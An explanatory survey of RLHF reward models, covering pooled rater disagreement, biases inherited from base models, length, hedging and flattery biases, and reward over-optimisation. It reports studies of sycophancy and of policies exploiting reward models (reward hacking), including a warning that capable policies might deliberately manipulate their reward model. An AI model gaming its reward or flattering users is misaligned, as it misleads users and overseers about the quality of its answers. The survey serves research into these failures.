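The best method beat unaided people at matching the original labels, even on subjective pairs. But those labels came from Skywork's own annotators, who had used AI tools and guidelines. The results therefore measure how well each method reproduces that small team's judgements, which may differ from the public's.

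Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The score combines the judgements of the annotators, the language models and whoever labelled the original 40 sources. The language models included GPT-4o and Claude, so the preferences of raters at OpenAI and Anthropic presumably influence the score indirectly too.

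### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose raters see three notes asking the neighbours to turn their music down. Note A makes a joke, note B is plain and polite, and note C is a formal letter. Sixty per cent of raters rank them A, B, C. The other 40% dislike the joke and rank them B, C, A.

Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C. The average win rates are (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 for A, (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7 for B, and (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 for C. If a model fits one score per note to equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, B ranks first. With A's score set to 0, B gets 0.31 and C gets −1.24. The model predicts that 42% of raters will prefer A to B, but 60% do.

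The reason lies in how the Bradley-Terry loss works. During training, the upward and downward pushes on A's score cancel out only when A's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

[σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A − r_C)] / 2 = 0.6

The same holds for B and C. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual average win rates.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Ordering options by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Here A averages 1.2 points per voter, B 1.4 and C 0.4. The proof assumes plenty of data, equal coverage of all pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

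The ranking depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A comes first. A also comes first if the formal letter is left out. So the choice between the joke and the plain note can depend on which other notes the developer sampled.

Real networks must also score answers that were not in their training data, which can make conflicting labels more harmful. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn irrelevant features, such as text formatting. They describe this finding as under-studied.

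### A distribution in place of a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. Instructions matter because some data sets combine choices by raters judging helpfulness with choices by raters judging harmlessness. The researchers address hidden context by having the reward model predict a probability distribution over scores for each answer.

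For the three notes, the model could give A a score of 2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, while B always gets 0.5 and C always gets −0.5. Drawing a score for each note from these distributions reproduces all three of the raters' choice rates exactly. The wide spread for A shows that raters disagree about it, but not which of them dislike the joke.

The developer must still decide how to use the distribution. A ranks first by the median but last by the lowest tenth. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the cautious option, using the low end of each distribution, on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. This made the system less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model.

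### Later results from social choice theory

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Ge, Halpern and colleagues applied it to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They assumed that each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and that the reward model must have the same form. Under that restriction, Bradley-Terry fitting can rank an answer below another that every rater likes less. It can also fail to return the majority's ranking even when a weighted sum could produce that ranking. The researchers showed that many similar losses have the same faults, and constructed a rule based on majority wins that avoids both.

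The first fault can't occur in the setting of the Borda result, because an answer that everyone prefers to another always has the higher average win rate. The fault arises because raising one answer's score in a weighted sum of features also changes the scores of answers with similar features. A real reward model also ends in a weighted sum, but it learns the features as well, so it has more freedom than the theorem allows. The theorem doesn't establish how often such failures happen in practice, which has to be measured.

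*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies "distortion", the worst-case ratio between the average benefit people would get from the best possible policy and the average benefit they get from the trained one. The paper assumes that answers benefit people by different amounts and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter, β, for how closely choices track benefits. For RLHF, distortion is at least about β even without a KL penalty. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs raters compare.

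An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps distortion to about β/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee. Instead of scoring each answer, it trains a policy to win at least half of its head-to-head comparisons with any other policy. These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that RLHF usually performs this badly.

### Whose opinions score highest

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested which social groups' opinions reward models favour. In 2024, Elle ran seven open reward models, including Starling and UltraRM. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with results for 60 groups defined by characteristics such as age, income, religion and political party.

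Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages using the exponential formula from Bradley-Terry, extended to more than two options. She then compared these with the percentage of people who chose each answer. The resulting alignment measure runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

Overall alignment depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 on PRISM, a second data set built from people's conversations with language models. The order of the groups was more consistent across models. On the Pew questions, the average correlation between the models' rankings of groups was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education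 best. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked higher than some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

Elle then tried to steer the models by adding a description of a group to the prompt. The description was either a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group as its answer. The effects were statistically significant but small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the groups better without steering. In a separate test of stereotypes, steering made two models more likely to score stereotyped sentences higher, and one less likely. The models' training data probably included few pairs in which the user's background changed which answer was better, so training did little to teach them to use it.

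The groups' consistent ranking may come partly from the method. Reward models aren't trained to score survey answers, and if a model's scores for the options are close together, its "opinions" will look almost evenly divided. A group whose members are divided will then match it better than a group that mostly agrees. This could help explain why groups with strong views ranked low. The study also can't separate the raters' influence from biases inherited from the base model, and it didn't train any policies on these scores. Its results are stronger evidence that a reward model can't represent everyone than that it represents Southerners in particular.

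### One pooled score or many preferences

There is a reasonable case for pooling. A developer who releases one model to everyone needs some way to settle disagreements. Ouyang and colleagues point out that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. Pooling also averages out the errors that account for some of the disagreement. Many prompts are fairly uncontroversial anyway. Liu and colleagues estimate that 74% of their pairs involve little controversy and 6% involve a lot.

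The Borda result can be the better decision overall. The plain note is nobody's last choice, while 40% of raters like the joke least, so sending the note is better if the majority would be almost as happy with it. But the comparisons don't record how strongly raters feel, so the same data would also put the plain note first if the majority loved the joke and the others barely cared.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) raises the deeper objection that preferences may not be a single quantity. Reinforcement learning comes partly from control engineering, where a reward can measure something definite, such as the energy a machine uses. Human preferences change over time, depend on how an interface presents the options, and may shift as a rater works through hundreds of examples. A person can also want one thing while wishing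 they wanted another.

The usual justification for representing preferences as numbers is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that a numerical scale can represent one person's choices if they meet certain consistency conditions, but it doesn't show how to combine different people's scales. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a few fairness conditions. One condition is that the group's choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates this condition when the formal letter's place in the rankings decides between the other notes. The economist John Harsanyi avoided the problem by assuming that we can compare how much different people gain. Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF makes a similar assumption without establishing it.

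The objection is convincing against anyone who treats the score as a measurement of human values. It is weaker against a developer who only wants answers that most users will find acceptable, since a rough compromise can serve that purpose. But the developer still has to decide whose preferences count and how much. Lambert and colleagues recommend that developers specify what a reward model should and shouldn't encode, and tell users which preferences it is meant to represent.

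## What the score contains besides the raters' judgements

A reward model's score depends on the language model it started from as well as on raters' preferences, so two reward models trained on the same comparisons can score the same answers differently. Surface features of the text, such as length and flattery, also affect the score. Raters sometimes favour these features, and reward models sometimes give higher scores for them even when raters don't.

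### Scoring every one-word answer

If answers are short enough, researchers can have a reward model score every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 tokens and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of program code. This method, which the researchers call exhaustive token search, shows which one-token answers a model scores highest and lowest.

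One developer had trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma model, and mostly to broken code in the Llama model.

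Words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", also scored very low. The researchers suspect that these words appear mainly in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. If so, raters were rejecting hostile answers, and the models learned to give the words themselves low scores.

The team also compared the models' rankings of about 7,500 items with a ranking from the website EloEverything, where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, the models put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order as the users did (a Kendall's tau of 0.29), where chance would give 50%. The users ranked "Universe" first and "Black people" about 200th. The models ranked "Universe" around 320th and "Black people" 6,591st.

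The site's users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and a differently worded question, so some of this gap is expected. But the models also differed a good deal from one another, with an average correlation of 0.55. Five of them ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first.

The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for how positive each word is, the effect remained in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for the "worst thing" question. Raters have no obvious reason to prefer a common word as the name of the worst thing in the world, which suggests that the effect comes from the underlying language models, which had to learn which words are common in order to predict text.

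### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses two categories from psychology to measure the difference between "love" and "freedom" more systematically. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". *Communion* covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each category.

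The researchers tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and recorded how each model ranked the dictionary's words. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal is evidence against a fixed preference for the words themselves, which would have raised their rank in both cases.

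The differences were clear but moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than a random draw from the lower group about 61% of the time. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. The top ten for Llama-based models also included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

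The results from a second dictionary, covering five moral themes, were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. On those themes, the models may differ more in which words they rank highly in general than in what they rate as good.

Comparing these ten models can't show where the difference comes from, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and the models come from several developers. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to the dictionary's nouns as answers. They found the same split, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in those that had only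 been pre-trained.

They then treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, like the one in DPO. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. The raw ratio is dominated by junk, however. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, though neither model would ever produce the token. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

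score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. A word with a 10% chance under Gemma and 50% under Llama scores 0.48, while the junk token scores almost zero. Of more than 85,000 tokens that the two small models share, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with model size, so the size of the reward models is unlikely to explain the original result.

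### Training runs that change only the base model

The best evidence comes from reward models that the team trained itself. It started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. It trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons collected by Skywork, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The team saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search to follow the bias through training.

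In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. The source of the data had little effect, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma.

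Many preference data sets, such as *HelpSteer2-Preference*, are far smaller than that. A developer with a few thousand comparisons may therefore be choosing some of the reward model's values by choosing its base model.

More data didn't always narrow the gaps between base models. In an exploratory test with a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, the reward model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow during the Skywork run, even after 106,000 comparisons. According to the main text, the gap with Gemma didn't close either, but the detailed appendix mentions only Llama. Two reward models from another developer still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

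These results come from single-word answers, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" may count for little when a model scores a page of advice about a tenancy dispute. Preliminary searches for somewhat longer answers gave similar patterns. The training runs used three model families and no model above 3 billion parameters. They also used low-rank adaptation, which saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additions. Training all the weights might erase more of the inherited bias. The researchers didn't train policies on these scores, so they haven't shown how much of the bias would reach a chatbot's users.

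Still, the two models in the controlled runs produced different scores from the same raters' choices. This rules out the simplest version of the idea that reward models distil human preferences.

### Length, hedging and flattery

Other unwanted influences on the score are easier to notice in ordinary answers. Researchers have known for years that reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not the extra length helps. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that reward models often gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user than to correct ones. Newer reward models have reduced both problems but not eliminated them.

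In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer almost three times as long. A good reward model should prefer either correct answer to the wrong one equally often.

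None of the five models did. The DeBERTa model often chose the correct answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, so it was apparently rewarding the padding. Several newer models, by contrast, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

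All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models still scored the confident one higher, even though it is more harmful.

To test for flattery, the researchers selected questions that each reward model got right. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the model scored that answer highest.

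| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

A perfect model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The Allen Institute's model comes closest to pure deference, since it accepted nearly all right suggestions and most wrong ones. The DeBERTa model's results look more like confusion, because even a right suggestion made it abandon the right answer 40% of the time.

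The three Skywork models shared a training procedure but started from different language models, and their agreement with wrong suggestions ranged from 24% to 43%. Model size probably explains some of that range. But the two 8-billion-parameter models also differed from each other, which fits the finding that the base model affects the score.

Reward models can also favour flattery in free-form answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took prompts in which the user states a misconception and sampled 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct them. On a significant share of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

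A reward model can also slightly favour answers that read like one company's chatbot. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of that model compared with the other nine. The average correlation with reward was only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. Unlike length, this resemblance would be hard for a rater to spot.

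### Rater error and model error

A reward model's score can be biased because raters preferred the wrong thing and the model learned their preferences accurately, or because raters chose sensibly and the model learned the wrong pattern from their choices. Better instructions to raters can fix only the first problem.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated the two by having people and models judge the same pairs of answers. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add it, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were rewrites and ideally differed only in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority choices with those of four reward models trained on Skywork data and three general-purpose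 language models acting as judges.

Across all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Models and people agreed most clearly on list formatting, where the models chose the list about as often as people did and conflicted with them on only about 15% of pairs. If chatbots' answers contain too many bullet points, raters' preferences are part of the cause.

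The reward models' preference for jargon and vagueness, however, looks like model error. The models chose the versions with these features much more often than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's on over half of the pairs.

The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority of people on 40.6% of pairs, so the two often favoured flattery in different pairs. The general-purpose judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

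Model error may arise from patterns in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts use technical terms in good answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of 54.4% corresponds to a score advantage of log(0.544/0.456), or 0.18. If two answers differ in nothing else, even this small advantage gives the jargon version the higher score every time.

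Counting wins can therefore make a small bias look large, so the study's figures are better evidence of each bias's direction than of its size. Different people judged the test pairs and rated the training data, so some apparent model error could be a difference in taste between the two groups. Neither point accounts for the vagueness results, because the researchers chose questions that call for specific answers and the models still tended to score broad claims higher.

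### Reading the features behind a score

The tests so far check for a suspected bias, such as one towards length. Another approach is to look inside the network for whatever affects the score. Researchers often do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents a model's internal state as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as an apology or a line of code.

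*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post, identifies features whose removal most changed the score of an older reward model with 7 billion parameters. A feature that responded to "I don't know" lowered the score, as did features that responded to parts of web addresses. Features for "You're right" and for an exchange of thanks raised it. These findings could be used to raise scores artificially. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its score, and conceding to a user who was wrong also raised the score. Removing the features usually cancelled only part of the effect, so the features don't fully explain it.

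A reader then counted the relevant phrases in the comparisons the reward model had learned from. A web address appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. Raters had therefore rejected the answer with the address 83% of the time, perhaps rightly, if chatbots had made the addresses up. The reward model learned to give lower scores to answers with web addresses in general. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, a much weaker pattern. The post's author expects a stronger reward model to be less crude.

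The same tool can be applied to the comparisons alone, which helps to separate raters' preferences from those a reward model introduces. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of readable features explain most of the preference signal across seven data sets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten per data set. One such feature was a multi-paragraph answer with headers.

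Developers can also build the features into the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, compute the score as a weighted sum of such features, so anyone can see which ones raised or lowered it. A developer can then change one feature's weight without retraining. When the researchers adjusted the weights of safety-related features, scores on safety data shifted as intended and other scores barely changed. The method's weakness is that the feature labels, such as "ethical considerations", are informed guesses that GPT-4o made after reading passages that activate each feature.

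### What happens when developers remove a bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases with extra training data. They took existing pairs of answers, rewrote the rejected answer to add jargon or another unwanted feature, and still labelled it as rejected. Training on these pairs reduced the average conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Conflict over length fell by only 3.4 points. Conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. These increases would be expected if the preferences for lists and flattery had mostly been the raters' own, since the new data taught the model to depart from them.

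Fein and colleagues changed the network's internal state instead. To find the direction that represents hedging, for example, they subtracted the average state for direct answers from the average state for hedged ones. They then removed that direction from every state before the final layer computed the score. Doing the same for length cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the method couldn't reduce flattery, or agreement with users who were wrong, without trade-offs such as less agreement with users who were right, presumably because the network represents both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

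Rubrics make a bias easier to find because each criterion has a visible weight. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such weights to preferences from a Gemma model that judged answers by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The weight for flattery was positive, even though the constitution discourages it. The researchers could require that weight to be zero or negative, and penalising flattery made the scores less sensitive to users' stated opinions. The positive weight also shows that bias can remain when an AI judge with written principles replaces human raters.

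Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama policy with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions also fell, from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, neither accuracy nor confidence changed. This is probably because hedging takes extra words and reward models already score it lower, so the length penalty favoured confident answers even more.

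The measure used to judge a correction can be misleading. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction for length, which reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. But within prompts, where scores are comparable, the four newest of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

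The team reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another taking its place. The team recommends that developers use the corrected score to optimise a policy or select answers, then check the resulting answers for accuracy and for changes in length, confidence and flattery.

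## What reinforcement learning does with the score

Reinforcement learning shifts a policy towards high-scoring answers. The size of the shift depends on the scores and on how heavily developers penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

### The objective

For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer sampled from the policy, r(x, y) is its score and π_ref is the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's answers, where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers x with y. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. Developers choose β, which sets how much the score must rise to offset a given divergence from the reference policy.

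Developers usually subtract β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] from the score of each sampled answer. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their PPO experiments. At that setting, if the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference policy to write an answer, that answer loses 0.05 × log 20 ≈ 0.15 points.

According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty is meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, and to stop the policy from giving the same answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this repetition would occur even with a perfect reward model. Without a penalty, the average score is highest when the policy always gives the top-scoring answer, so a chatbot asked twice for a poem would give the same poem both times.

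### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy gives each answer a probability equal to its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by the total of these products over all answers, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Substituting this for the score turns the objective into

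β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the second term. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that take a series of steps.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which score 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.5 × exp(0) = 0.50, 0.3 × exp(1) = 0.82 and 0.2 × exp(2) = 1.48. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.79, gives the second row of the table.

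| Policy | Answer A (score 0) | Answer B (score 1) | Answer C (score 2) | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best for β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best for β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

With β = 1, the best policy has an average score of 1.35 and a KL divergence of 0.32, so its objective value is 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. Always giving answer C would raise the average score to 2, but it would also raise the KL divergence to log(1/0.2) = 1.61. The objective value would then be 0.39, which is lower than the reference policy's 0.70.

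The same reward model therefore yields different policies depending on β, and the raters' comparisons don't determine which β is right. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of two points means that raters prefer C to A by odds of about 7.4 to 1. With β = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds of giving C rather than A by the same 7.4. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 7.4 squared, or about 55.

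The solution removes one ambiguity in the scores, the unknown constant for each prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies all the weights by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) cancels it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the same solution.

The formula also shows how the penalty can fail. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, an answer that the reference policy could never write keeps a probability of zero. But language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference policy writes some strange answer once in a million times, and all its other answers score 0. With β = 1, that answer would need a score of about 14 to make up half of the best policy's output. With β = 0.05, it would need only 0.7, so a modest scoring error could make one very rare answer dominate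 the output.

Actual training may never reach the exact solution. Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. PPO and similar algorithms only approximate the solution from sampled answers, so they can't reinforce an answer the model never samples.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the reward model's score after people's real preference for the answers has stopped rising. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which the policy learned to exploit.

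OpenAI observed over-optimisation with human raters in its early work on summaries. When the researchers optimised the policy hard enough, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences, so people tended to prefer the lower-scoring summaries.

Measuring this in detail would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement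 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the substitution by arguing that a small model imitating a large one resembles a large reward model imitating human judgement, which is more complex still.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score followed a simple formula for each method:

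best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, a describes the early gains and b the later losses. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later tested n up to 60,000.

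Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so it gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

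Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average would then be, on average, 1 point better than average. Optimisation would raise the true quality by only half as much as the score, but the answers would keep improving.

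The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because it measures only the gap between a reward model and its labels. Raters' labels can themselves differ from what people want, for instance when raters choose an answer that only looks correct. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas might fail for policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

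Researchers have since found the same pattern in other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimisation in RLHF, direct preference optimisation and selection among finished answers. Over-optimisation can begin before training completes its first pass through the data.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating the task as a choice among answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. The average improvement can't exceed

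σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, applies because a policy that stays close to the reference policy can't be very selective. The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the rest.

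If K is smaller than the data term, more data won't help until developers let the policy move further. If the data term is smaller, further optimisation brings no real improvement and risks over-optimisation. The researchers therefore recommend increasing K with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Improvement is slow in either case. Ignoring p and the constants, doubling the best gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

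They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. But log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) when added noise changed about a third of the labels. The evidence for rapidly diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They also used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted answers sampled from a fixed model rather than training policies.

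NVIDIA had trouble with larger policies exploiting the reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which casts some doubt on Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size makes little difference. Their study compared only two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

Developers can limit over-optimisation by collecting new comparisons during training. They can then train each new reward model on answers from the current policy, including those that exploited the previous reward model. In the formula for reinforcement learning, splitting training into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances covered in each stage add up, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. Developers can also combine several reward models or lower the score where a reward model is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues, reviewing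 earlier work, report that such methods can reduce the harm.

### Why benchmark accuracy predicts training results only loosely

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts typical accuracy on held-out preference data at 60–75% at best. Raters agree with one another at a similar rate, so some of the errors may reflect disagreement that no single score could predict.

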